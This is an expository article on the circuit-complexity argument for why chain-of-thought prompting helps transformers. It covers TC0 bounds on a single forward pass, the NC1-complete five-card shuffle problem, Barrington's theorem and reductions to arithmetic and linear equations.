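# Why chain-of-thought prompting helps: the circuit-complexity argument about model size

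## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model writes, and then reads back, before it gives its answer. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to do this, either by showing it a few worked solutions or by adding an instruction such as "let's think step by step". On questions that take several steps, such as arithmetic problems, models often do much better this way than when they answer at once. One explanation comes from circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many simple logic gates, in how many layers, are needed to solve a problem. According to this explanation, for some problems a model that answers at once would have to be enormous once the question gets long, while a small model can reach the same answers if it writes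 out its steps.

### Five cards and a list of shuffles

Five cards, A to E, lie in a row. A five-digit string describes a shuffle of them, with each digit giving the old place of the card that moves into that position. For example, 42315 swaps the cards in places 1 and 4 and leaves the other three alone. The product of a list of shuffles is the single shuffle that has the same effect as performing the whole list in order.

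Take the list 42315, 23451, 21354. With pen and paper the work looks like this:

| Next shuffle | Cards afterwards | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 42315 | D B C A E | 42315 |
| 23451 | B C A E D | 23154 |
| 21354 | C B A D E | 32145 |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one new shuffle, so each takes the same amount of work however long the list is.

To give the answer at once, a person has to trace each place back through the shuffles. The last shuffle moved a card from place 2 to place 1, the second had moved that card from place 3 to place 2, and the first left place 3 unchanged, so the card in place 1 is C. The other four places have to be traced the same way. A person can just about do this mentally for three shuffles, but each additional shuffle adds a step to every trace.

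Someone with many helpers can work faster by having them merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces a list of 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer. If the rules allow only two rounds for a list of 64, each helper must merge eight shuffles at once, and the obvious tool is a lookup table. Five cards have 120 possible orders, so that table has 120⁸ entries, about 4 × 10¹⁶. Merging in pairs takes six rounds but needs a table of only 14,400 entries. The whole argument depends on what is, in effect, an open question, which is whether a cleverer method with a fixed number of rounds could avoid this growth in table size.

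Mathematicians call this the word problem of S5, the group of all orderings of five objects. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small models on it with the running products as the chain. The problem models many ordinary tasks that involve keeping track of changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) treats each shuffle as an action and each running product as the resulting state of the world. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that the shuffle problem can be encoded as the task of working out a chess position from a list of moves, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) has a similar proof for following five or more shuffled objects through a video. The number five matters because the orderings of four or fewer objects form a solvable group, and shallow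 circuits that can count are enough for those, as *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) recounts.

### What a transformer does with the list

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, with more weight on positions whose content is more relevant to it. A small network then updates the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

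Precision is the number of bits the model uses for each number, typically 16 or 32. Constant precision stays the same however long the input is. Theorists often assume log precision, which grows with the logarithm of the input length. It is about 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million, times some constant, which is just enough for a number to identify any position in the input.

Within a layer, every position can do its work at the same time, because it needs only results from the layer below. A longer question therefore adds positions and no layers. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, describe it, a longer input makes the computation wider and never deeper, and only a token that the model writes and then takes in again adds depth. Let $f(x)$ be the token that a forward pass produces from the text $x$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power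 of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define the text after $k$ written tokens by

$$f^{0}(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^{k}(x) \cdot f(f^{k}(x)),$$

where the dot means "followed by". The model stays the same throughout and the text grows. Suppose a four-layer model reads a hundred shuffles. If it answers at once, information from the first shuffle passes through four layers on its way to the answer. If it writes a hundred running products, one token each, the same information can pass through four hundred. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this the model's "effective depth".

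### Circuits and the ladder of classes

A circuit is a network of logic gates, wired without loops. Each gate computes one bit from the bits wired into it. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. Circuit size is the number of gates. Circuit depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which amounts to running time if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready. Both size and depth depend on how many inputs a gate may have. Computing the OR of 1,024 bits takes 1,023 gates and a depth of ten if every gate has two inputs, but only one gate if there is no limit.

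A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. The family is uniform if one simple rule generates all its circuits. Without uniformity, a designer could build a separate answer into the circuit for each length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that some problems no computer program can solve would then have tiny circuits.

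Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. Five classes matter here. For uniform circuits, each class contains the ones above it. "Polynomial size" means that the number of gates is at most a constant times some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$.

| Class | Resources | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Adding two whole numbers |
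| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, so that one layer can count | Deciding whether most of the input bits are 1 |
| NC1 | Depth growing with log $n$, polynomial size; gates with two inputs | The product of a list of five-card shuffles |
| Logarithmic space (L) | An ordinary computer whose working memory grows only with log $n$ | Deciding whether a route joins two points in an undirected network |
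| P | An ordinary computer, in a number of steps polynomial in $n$ | Computing the output of a given circuit on given inputs |

The shuffle problem is in NC1 because the pairing method merges each pair of shuffles with a small circuit of fixed size and finishes in about log₂ $n$ rounds.

TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because no AC0 circuit family can compute majority. Nobody has proved that any class higher on the ladder is larger than the one before it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that even whether TC0 equals P remains open. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the shuffle problem is NC1-complete, which means that it is in NC1 and very shallow circuits can translate any other problem in NC1 into a list of shuffles. If TC0 circuits could multiply shuffles, the two classes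 would therefore be the same. A problem is inherently serial if no family of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits solves it, so the shuffle problem is inherently serial only if TC0 ≠ NC1.

### The claim, loosely and then exactly

For some problems, the size of a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers immediately would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the question. A small transformer can solve these problems at every length if it writes out intermediate steps.

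Stated exactly, the first half of the claim is that if TC0 ≠ NC1, then for any number of layers $L$ and any polynomial $Q$, there is an input length $n$ at which no log-precision transformer with $L$ layers and width at most $Q(n)$ gives the right product for every list of shuffles when it answers at once. This is because a TC0 circuit can compute anything that such a model can compute in one forward pass. Feng and colleagues prove statements of this form for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. The second half is that some transformer whose depth and width stay the same for all $n$ does solve the problem if it writes the running products.

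Even a mild case of faster-than-polynomial growth is severe. At $n$ = 1,024, $n^{\log_2 n}$ equals 2¹⁰⁰, while $n^3$ is 2³⁰. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which a model starts to fail. It fixes the number of layers and the polynomial before the length, so a very wide model might cope with every list that anyone will ever type in. The bound also applies to width at a fixed depth, so a designer could avoid it by adding layers as the questions get longer. The theorem also concerns models that must be correct on every list. As He and colleagues stress, a problem can be inherently serial in this worst-case sense while a shallow model still answers nearly all of its instances correctly. Finally, the claim is about which weights exist and leaves open whether training will find them.

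This claim differs from the looser explanation people often give, that more tokens mean more computation, which is true because every token requires another forward pass. Feng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the problems' "parallel complexity" rather than the total amount of work. Summing a million numbers takes a lot of work, but helpers can do nearly all of it at the same time. Combining a thousand shuffles takes less work, but if the conjecture holds, no fixed number of rounds is enough without an explosion in size. Once a running product is written down, it enters the bottom layer as though it had been part of the question, so the next pass can start from it. A row of dots adds positions to compute in but gives the next pass no intermediate result to use.

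Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran this comparison before the theory existed, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They prompted models to write only dots, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem, and accuracy was about the same as with no chain of thought. It was also about the same when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer, too late to affect it. Both results fit the circuit account, but the dots test is weak evidence for it because nobody had trained these models to use dots.

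### Where the idea came from

Researchers had trained models to write out rationales for arithmetic problems as early as 2017, before the theory was developed. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called the intermediate text a "scratchpad". They suspected that it helps because a model that must answer directly has one forward pass, with a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is. Later work made this explanation precise. For addition problems such as 29 + 57, they wrote out the schoolbook method digit by digit, with the carries. They fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads solved the task, while the models without them failed at every size tested. On short synthetic Python programs, tracing the variables line by line raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter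 model from 20% to 41.5%. But with only 374 human-written programming tasks to learn from, direct prediction scored 10% and the scratchpad 5%.

Addition is a poor first example for the circuit argument because it lies in AC0, so the argument doesn't rule out a shallow model of moderate size adding two long numbers in a single pass. The scratchpad must have helped with addition in some other way, most likely by making the method easier to learn.

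Wei and colleagues then showed that large models needed no special training. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent chains that made no sense. This is compatible with a theory in which chains let small models do the work of huge ones, because the theorems are about the best weights a small model could have, while the experiment used whatever weights general training had produced.

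Complexity theorists began studying why chain-of-thought prompting helps in 2023, when Feng and colleagues first stated the argument in terms of model size. A few months later, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes. They showed that transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P. In 2024, Li and colleagues gave a construction in which each token the transformer writes records the output of one gate of a circuit.

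## Why is a single forward pass no stronger than a shallow circuit?

A TC0 circuit can compute anything that a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by replacing each operation in the model with a small circuit.

### Arithmetic on short numbers is a table lookup

In a log-precision model, each value has $c\log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$, so it has only $2^{c\log_2 n} = n^c$ possible settings. A circuit can therefore compute any function of the value from a table with one row per setting. The first layer uses NOT gates to negate each input bit. The second has one AND gate per row, which outputs 1 only if the input matches that row. The third has one OR gate per output bit, which outputs 1 if the matching row has a 1 for that bit. For $m$ output bits, these three layers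 use at most $n^c + c\log_2 n + m$ gates.

The same method handles functions of two values, such as multiplication and division, with a table of $n^{2c}$ rows. The exponential function takes only one value, so its table has $n^c$ rows. At $n$ = 1,024 and $c$ = 2, each value has 20 bits, so the exponential table has about a million rows and the multiplication table about a trillion. A table that large is impractical, and much smaller multiplication circuits exist, but the proof only requires the number of rows to be a fixed power of $n$.

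### Adding n numbers takes majority gates

Attention averages up to $n$ values, which together have $cn\log_2 n$ bits. A lookup table for every combination of those bits would need $n^{cn}$ rows, which grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, so the circuit has to count instead.

A majority gate with some of its inputs fixed at 0 or 1 becomes a gate that outputs 1 when at least $k$ of the other inputs are 1. A circuit can count the 1s among 1,000 bits by using 1,000 such gates side by side, one for each $k$ from 1 to 1,000. If 437 of the bits are 1, the first 437 gates output 1 and the rest output 0, and a few more layers turn that pattern into the binary number 437. Counting the 1s among a million bits would take more gates but the same depth.

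A circuit can add $N$ whole numbers of $N$ bits each by first splitting their columns into blocks about $\log_2 N$ wide. Within each block, a bit worth 4 feeds into the counting gates four times, a bit worth 8 feeds in eight times, and so on, so the count equals the block's sum. Each sum is at most twice as wide as its block, so the sums of the odd-numbered blocks don't overlap and can be placed end to end to form one long number. The sums of the even-numbered blocks form another, and an AC0 circuit can add the two.

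Floating-point numbers have an exponent as well as digits, so Merrill and Sabharwal first convert all the summands to whole numbers on a common scale. The circuit adds these exactly, then cuts the total to the permitted number of bits. The whole numbers can be long, but at log precision their length is polynomial in $n$.

### From one layer to the whole model

In the kind of attention that real models use, position $i$ receives

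$$a_i = \sum_{j} \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i}\, v_j, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ scores how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$, and $v_j$ is the information at position $j$. This way of turning scores into weights is known as softmax. The circuit for one layer follows the formula from the inside out:

| Step | Copies side by side | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Score every pair of positions | Up to $n^2$ | Multiplication tables, then a sum over the width |
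| Exponentiate each score | Up to $n^2$ | Table |
| Add the exponentials to get $Z_i$ | $n$ | Counting gates |
| Divide by $Z_i$ and multiply by $v_j$ | Up to $n^2$ × width | Tables |
| Add the results to get $a_i$ | $n$ × width | Counting gates |
| Apply the small network at each position | $n$ | Tables and counting gates |

Each step has constant depth, so each layer does too, and $L$ layers form a stack of $L$ constant-depth blocks. The circuit has polynomial size because it contains polynomially many copies, each with polynomially many gates. Extra attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) only add copies.

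Merrill and Sabharwal give a formula for the depth in a simplified model, where everything stored at one position fits into $c\log_2 n$ bits. One table then computes each score, another computes each weighted value, and a third does everything that follows attention. If a sum takes depth $d_\oplus$, the whole circuit has depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)L,$$

where the extra 3 is for the table that turns tokens and their positions into initial values. A four-layer model gives $39 + 8d_\oplus$, whether the list has ten shuffles or ten million.

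If the width grows with $n$, as the claim allows, the contents of a position no longer fit into one table, so the circuit has to handle each number separately, as in the list of steps above. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyzes softmax this way and shows that depth $d_\oplus + 6$ is enough to compute the attention weights from the scores.

### Why no choice of weights escapes

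A trained model's weights are constants, so in the circuit they only affect what the tables contain. Different weights change which rows lead to a 1, but not the number of rows or layers. Merrill and Sabharwal don't assume that scores come from the usual formula or that the network at each position has the usual form, because any function of so few bits can be written as a table. The bound therefore holds for any weights, whether they come from training or are set by hand.

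Their main theorem also shows that the circuits form a uniform family, meaning that a program whose memory grows only with $\log n$ can print the circuit for each length $n$. The program needs so little memory because it only tracks a few counters, such as the current layer and position. One forward pass is therefore no harder than deciding whether two points in an undirected network are connected. Uniformity here assumes one model for all lengths, whereas Li and colleagues allow a different model for each length, which gives non-uniform circuits.

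*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* extends the argument from attention to S4 and Mamba, two alternatives to the transformer that update a running state by a rule of the form $h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$. This rule unrolls into a sum in which each term contains a product of the $A$s. In Mamba these matrices are diagonal, so the products reduce to multiplying up to $n$ ordinary numbers, which TC0 circuits can do. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

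### How precision and attention change the class

If precision stays constant as the input grows, the model loses the ability to count. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number format with three significant bits, which can represent 8 and 10 but rounds 9 to 8. If you start at zero in this format and keep adding 1, the total stops at 8, so eight 1s and eight hundred 1s have the same sum. The order of addition also matters, since (1 + 4) + 5 gives 10 but 1 + (4 + 5) gives 8.

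Li and colleagues proved that a constant-precision model that rounds after every addition can solve only AC0 problems in one pass, even if its width grows polynomially. They treat the running total as the state of a machine that reads the summands one at a time. The machine has a fixed number of states, one for each number the format can represent. Rounded addition preserves order: if one total is at least as large as another, it remains so after the same number is added to both. Repeating the same summands can therefore push a total up or down until it stops changing, but can never make it alternate between two values. Such a machine can't track whether a count is odd or even, and a classical theorem shows that AC0 circuits can simulate every machine of this kind.

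Rounding also matters at log precision. Merrill and Sabharwal assume the model adds all $n$ numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, but in practice computers round after each addition. Li and colleagues showed that the TC0 bound still holds with step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. They left the floating-point case open.

Changing the attention mechanism can also remove the ability to count, whatever the precision. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, studied an idealised attention that puts all its weight on the single position with the highest score. This requires only comparing scores, not adding anything up. With one head per layer, the contents of a position depend on at most two tokens after the first layer and at most $2^L$ after $L$ layers. Because $2^L$ doesn't grow with $n$, a position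 has only polynomially many possible contents, which $O(\log n)$ bits can distinguish. These models therefore stay within AC0, and Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*, found AC0 problems that these models can't solve.

Hao and colleagues also showed that attention can compute majority, which is outside AC0, if it averages over all the positions that tie for the highest score. When every position ties, the average of a string of 0s and 1s is the fraction of 1s, and the model then only has to compare this with one half. In a string of 1,001 bits, 500 ones and 501 ones give fractions that differ by about 0.001, and distinguishing them takes roughly ten bits of precision. The precision needed grows with log $n$, where $n$ is the string's length. He and colleagues explain that this is why log precision is enough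 for counting but constant precision isn't.

*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) showed that non-uniform TC0 circuits can simulate transformers with averaging attention. Strobl (2023) showed in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* that uniform circuits suffice. Merrill and Sabharwal later strengthened their result for softmax attention to a stricter form of uniformity, according to a survey by Strobl and colleagues.

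All of this left a possible escape route, because transformers as defined on paper use real numbers, and rounding might be what holds them back. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, largely closed it by proving that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even with polynomially many bits per value. Lookup tables are useless here, since a value with $n$ bits has $2^n$ settings. Chiang relies instead on known constant-depth circuits that multiply $n$ long numbers together or divide one by another. To compute $e^x$, the circuit writes $x$ as $k\ln 2 + r$, with $r$ between 0 and $\ln 2$, and uses

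$$e^x \approx 2^k \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \frac{r^i}{i!}.$$

The number of terms $N$ only has to grow in proportion to the number of bits, and the circuit computes all the terms in parallel. For averaging attention with rational weights and no layer normalisation (a rescaling step that most real models include), Chiang needs no rounding. The circuit keeps each value as an exact fraction, whose length grows by a factor of about $n$ with each layer and so stays polynomial for a fixed number of layers. Chiang acknowledges that nobody could run a model at this precision, but the result shows that one pass stays within TC0 even when a single value has enough bits to store the entire input.

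In their August 2026 survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta sort most of these results by attention and precision. They attribute the step from AC0 to TC0 to a single operation, averaging $n$ numbers.

| Attention | Bits per value | Class | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one position | Any number | AC0 | Hao and colleagues |
| Softmax | Constant | AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Averages over ties | Proportional to log $n$ | TC0 | Strobl |
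| Softmax | Proportional to log $n$ | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | Polynomial in $n$ | TC0 | Chiang |

Circuits can also be translated into transformers with softmax attention. Li and colleagues showed that if the width may grow polynomially, log-precision models can solve every problem in TC0 in one pass, and constant-precision models can solve every problem in AC0. So no proof could lower either bound.

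Two models in the same circuit class can still differ in what they can do. For every $p$, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (*Every Bit Counts*, 2026) constructed a string-equality task that a one-layer transformer can do with $p$ bits of fixed-point precision but no one-layer transformer can do with $p-1$ bits.

### A longer input makes the circuit wider

Going from 1,000 shuffles to 2,000 doubles the number of positions and quadruples the number of pairs of positions. Each sum has twice as many inputs, and each table has more rows. The circuit needs more gates but no more layers, because all the copies of a step run in parallel and a majority gate can have any number of inputs. Adding polynomially many tokens to the prompt, whether as worked examples, documents or rows of dots, also adds gates without adding layers.

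Adding layers makes the matching circuit deeper. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that if a model repeats its layers about $(\log n)^k$ times, the circuit's depth also grows in proportion to $(\log n)^k$.

Running many copies of a model and letting them vote adds only size. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that a TC0 circuit can simulate a majority vote over polynomially many separate chains of thought, each of constant length. The paper applies this result to a graph problem in which the model must say which of two points is connected to a third. If TC0 doesn't contain all of L, the vote does barely better than guessing on large graphs.

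Short chains are still limited to TC0, because a constant number of extra forward passes adds only constant depth to the circuit. If the model writes $n$ tokens, the depth grows in proportion to $n$, and the circuit is no longer in TC0.

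## Which problems would force a model that answers at once to become very large?

Assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1, Feng and colleagues proved that a model that answers at once would have to become very large to evaluate long arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations.

Both tasks use arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, where the only numbers are 0 to $p-1$ and results wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 11, 1 − 2 is 10, so 1 + 5 × (1 − 2) becomes 1 + 5 × 10, then 1 + 6, then 7. Every number fits in a single token. The theorems hold for every prime, even 2, so the difficulty can't come from large numbers.

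### What the theorems promise at a given length

The theorem for arithmetic has this form:

$$\forall p\;\;\forall L\;\;\forall Q\;\;\exists n\;\;\forall \theta\;\;\exists x:\quad T_\theta(x) \neq \text{the value of } x.$$

Here $T_\theta$ is a log-precision transformer with weights $\theta$, $L$ layers and width at most $Q(n)$, and $x$ is an expression of length at most $n$. The theorem for equations is the same, with the number of variables $m$ in place of $n$.

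The order of the symbols matters, and it helps to think of a game between a designer and a critic. The designer commits to, say, 100 layers and a width of at most $n^3$. The critic then names a length. The designer may choose any weights at all, even weights that work only for that length, and the critic has to find one expression that the model gets wrong. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the critic can always win. (Since the designer chooses the weights after hearing the length, the assumption has to cover TC0 circuits built separately for each length.)

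If the input length is fixed before the model is chosen, at 1,000 tokens for example, some model with very few layers can get every expression of that length right. Feng and colleagues point out that $n$ attention heads can copy a whole input of length $n$ into the last position, where a large enough network can approximate any function of it. The theorem doesn't establish how wide such a model must be.

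The theorem does imply, however, that any given polynomial width fails at infinitely many lengths. Suppose a width of $n^3$ were too small at only finitely many lengths. The designer could then add to $n^3$ a constant large enough to cover those lengths, and the new polynomial would never fail, which contradicts the theorem.

### From true-or-false formulas to arithmetic

The proof is a reduction. It shows that if shallow circuits could solve arithmetic, they could also solve a problem already known to be hard. For arithmetic, that problem is deciding whether a formula such as (1 AND NOT 0) OR 0 is true, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Buss (1987), in *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME*, proved in effect that this problem is NC1-complete.

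Feng and colleagues translate formulas into arithmetic with three rules:

| Formula | Expression |
|---|---|
| NOT a | 1 − a |
| a AND b | a × b |
| a OR b | 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b) |

The formula above becomes 1 − (1 − 1 × (1 − 0)) × (1 − 0), which is 1. The rule for OR writes a and b once each, so the length grows only by a constant factor. The shorter rule a + b − a × b gives the same values but writes each twice, so thirty nested ORs could make the expression about a billion times longer. The translator also has to match brackets, which takes counting that a TC0 circuit can do.

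Suppose some fixed-depth model of polynomial width could evaluate every expression at once. Then a TC0 circuit could too, since it can simulate the model. With the translator in front, the circuit could evaluate every true-or-false formula. By Buss's theorem, it could then solve every problem in NC1, so TC0 would equal NC1.

The first half of Buss's theorem is that any NC1 circuit can be rewritten as a formula of polynomial length. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate, so we rewrite the circuit by copying every gate whose output goes to several. A circuit of depth $d$ with two inputs per gate unfolds into a formula with at most $2^d$ inputs. In NC1 the depth is about $c\log_2 n$, so the formula has at most $n^c$ inputs.

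The other half, that NC1 circuits can evaluate any formula, took longer to prove because brackets can nest almost as deeply as the formula is long. Evaluating a formula of a thousand symbols from the innermost bracket outwards might take hundreds of rounds. Buss, Cook and colleagues (1990), in *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation*, describe a faster method as a game. In each round, one player claims values for up to four parts of the formula and the other disputes one of the claims. This halves the stretch of formula in dispute, so a formula of 1,024 symbols takes at most 11 rounds. A circuit of logarithmic depth can check all possible plays in parallel.

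### How a list of shuffles can compute

Shuffling five cards is as hard as evaluating formulas, though this is less obvious. *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (Barrington, 1986) studied programs that read one input bit at a time and remember only which of a few states they are in. It proved that with five states and polynomially many steps, such programs can solve exactly the problems in NC1. One of those problems is majority, even though five states are far too few to keep a running count. The result refuted a published conjecture, and Barrington recalled in his lecture *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem* (2019) that he had set out to prove that these programs are weak.

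His construction turns a circuit and its input into a list of shuffles. Each instruction reads one input bit and adds one of two shuffles to the list, depending on the bit. Doing all the shuffles in order leaves the cards as they were if the circuit's answer is no, and has the effect of a particular five-cycle if the answer is yes. A five-cycle is a shuffle that, when repeated, takes each card through all five places.

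The main difficulty is computing AND. In the notation used earlier, let 23451 stand for "the first condition holds" and 31524 for "the second condition holds". Their reverses are 51234 and 24153, and 12345 leaves everything in place. The program for AND lists the first shuffle, the second, the reverse of the first and the reverse of the second:

| First | Second | List of shuffles | Cards afterwards |
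|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 12345, 12345, 12345, 12345 | A B C D E |
| Yes | No | 23451, 12345, 51234, 12345 | A B C D E |
| No | Yes | 12345, 31524, 12345, 24153 | A B C D E |
| Yes | Yes | 23451, 31524, 51234, 24153 | D A E C B |

If only one condition holds, its shuffle and the reverse cancel out. If both hold, each shuffle keeps the other from canceling, and the cards end up moved. Mathematicians call this pattern, $xyx^{-1}y^{-1}$, the commutator of $x$ and $y$. It leaves the cards in place exactly when the order of $x$ and $y$ makes no difference.

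The combined shuffle here is 41532, which is again a five-cycle, so it can serve as the "yes" of a further AND. If the next step needs a different five-cycle, relabelling the places can turn any five-cycle into any other, and the program can include the relabelling in its first and last shuffles without getting longer. For NOT, following a program with the reverse of its five-cycle turns "yes" into no change and "no" into a five-cycle, again without lengthening the list. OR can be built from AND and NOT.

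An AND gate needs four lists, two for each of its inputs, so each layer of the circuit makes the list up to four times longer. A circuit of depth $d$ therefore needs at most $4^d$ shuffles, or about a million for depth 10. For an NC1 circuit of depth $c\log_2 n$, the bound is $4^{c\log_2 n} = n^{2c}$, which is polynomial in $n$. This completes the proof that the shuffle problem is NC1-complete.

The trick fails with four cards. A commutator of four-card shuffles is always an even shuffle (one made of an even number of swaps), and a commutator of even shuffles belongs to a set of just four shuffles. Order makes no difference within that set, so commutators of its members leave the cards unchanged. By the third nested AND, "yes" and "no" produce the same shuffle. A group is solvable if taking commutators repeatedly always ends with nothing changed, and Barrington notes that the smallest unsolvable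 group is the 60 even shuffles of five cards. He had also proved that programs using three-card shuffles need exponential length to compute the AND of all their input bits. He and others conjecture the same for every solvable group.

### The same shuffles as equations and as a graph

For linear equations, Feng and colleagues start from Barrington's theorem. Their method works for any machine with a fixed number of states, and a simple case is a machine that follows one card. Take card C and the list from the start, 42315, 23451, 21354. Let $x_{i,q}$ be 1 if C is in place $q$ after $i$ shuffles, and 0 if it isn't. C begins in place 3, so $x_{0,3} = 1$ and the other four starting values are 0. Each shuffle then adds five equations, among them

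$$x_{1,3} = x_{0,3}, \qquad x_{2,2} = x_{1,3}, \qquad x_{3,1} = x_{2,2}.$$

Solving the system gives $x_{3,1} = 1$, so C ends up in place 1. Three shuffles take 21 variables, including one for the final answer, and a hundred shuffles take 506. Following a single card is enough for Barrington's lists, because a five-cycle moves every card. The translation is very easy to do in parallel, since each equation depends on at most one shuffle.

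The solution to a system of equations is a list of values, so a model that writes them one at a time is already producing something like a chain of thought. This left a gap in the argument, which Feng and colleagues closed by ordering the variables so that the model must write the decisive one first, after a single forward pass.

The shuffle problem can also be drawn as a graph, with a point for each place after each shuffle and an arrow from each card's old place to its new one. The arrows form five separate routes, and finding where a card ends up means following its route to the end. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* uses a reduction from shuffles to reachability, and from there to a task with two separate chains of arrows. The model receives all the arrows in scrambled order and a starting point, and has to name the end of that point's chain. For any fixed number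 of layers, there is a chain length at which no weights give a perfect average score when the model answers at once. However, the result only shows that the score is below 100% by some margin, which may be small.

### Which tasks are hard and which are easy

Researchers have sorted many familiar problems into those inside TC0 and those believed to be outside it. The hard problems in this table are all at least as hard as the shuffle problem, so they are all outside TC0, assuming only that TC0 ≠ NC1.

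| Problem | Class | In TC0? |
|---|---|---|
| Product of five-card shuffles | NC1-complete | Probably not |
| Value of a true-or-false formula | NC1-complete | Probably not |
| Arithmetic expressions, modulo a prime | At least as hard as NC1 | Probably not |
| Linear equations, modulo a prime | At least as hard as NC1 | Probably not |
| Whether a route joins two points in an undirected network | L-complete | Probably not |
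| Output of a given circuit | P-complete | Probably not |
| Whether a given grammar generates a given string | P-complete | Probably not |
| Adding two numbers | AC0 | Yes |
| Whether the number of 1s is odd (parity) | TC0 | Yes |
| Multiplying two numbers, or a list of $n$ numbers | TC0 | Yes |
| Sorting | TC0 | Yes |
| Products in a solvable group | TC0 | Yes |

Evaluating a circuit is probably harder than evaluating a formula because a circuit can use one gate's result several times. Making a separate copy of the gate for each use turns the circuit into a formula, but if each of 100 layers uses the previous layer's result twice, the formula has $2^{100}$ copies of the bottom layer.

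How hard it is to check whether a context-free grammar generates a string depends on whether the grammar is part of the input. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings by replacing one symbol at a time, like those that define the syntax of most programming languages. If the grammar is part of the input and may include rules that delete a symbol, the problem is P-complete. If the grammar is fixed, some languages are still as hard as anything in NC1. One example is the set of all true formulas, which a context-free grammar can generate. Feng and colleagues first treated the fixed-grammar problem as P-complete too, but later corrected their theorem to rely on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1.

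Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that a single forward pass can't solve under similar assumptions, including satisfiability (whether any setting of the variables makes a formula true) and planning. These are weaker examples of what written steps can do, because a model with a chain of polynomial length can solve only problems in P, and satisfiability is outside P unless P = NP.

### Hard problems can take less work than easy ones

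A very shallow circuit can sort numbers, even though sorting looks like a step-by-step job. The circuit compares every pair of numbers at once, then counts how many others are smaller than each number. That count gives the number's place in the sorted list, with ties going to whichever number came first. Sorting a thousand numbers this way takes 499,500 comparisons, far more than a good step-by-step method needs, but no comparison depends on the result of another.

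Some problems in which order matters can also be split up this way. Suppose a person walks around a ring of chairs, following two kinds of instruction, "step" and "turn round". The direction of each step depends only on whether the number of earlier turns is odd or even. A circuit can count the turns before every step in parallel, then add the forward steps and subtract the backward ones. For "step, turn, step, step", the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the walker ends one chair behind the start. These moves form a solvable group. Every solvable group breaks down into a fixed number of counting stages like these, but the group of shuffles of five cards isn't solvable and doesn't break down this way.

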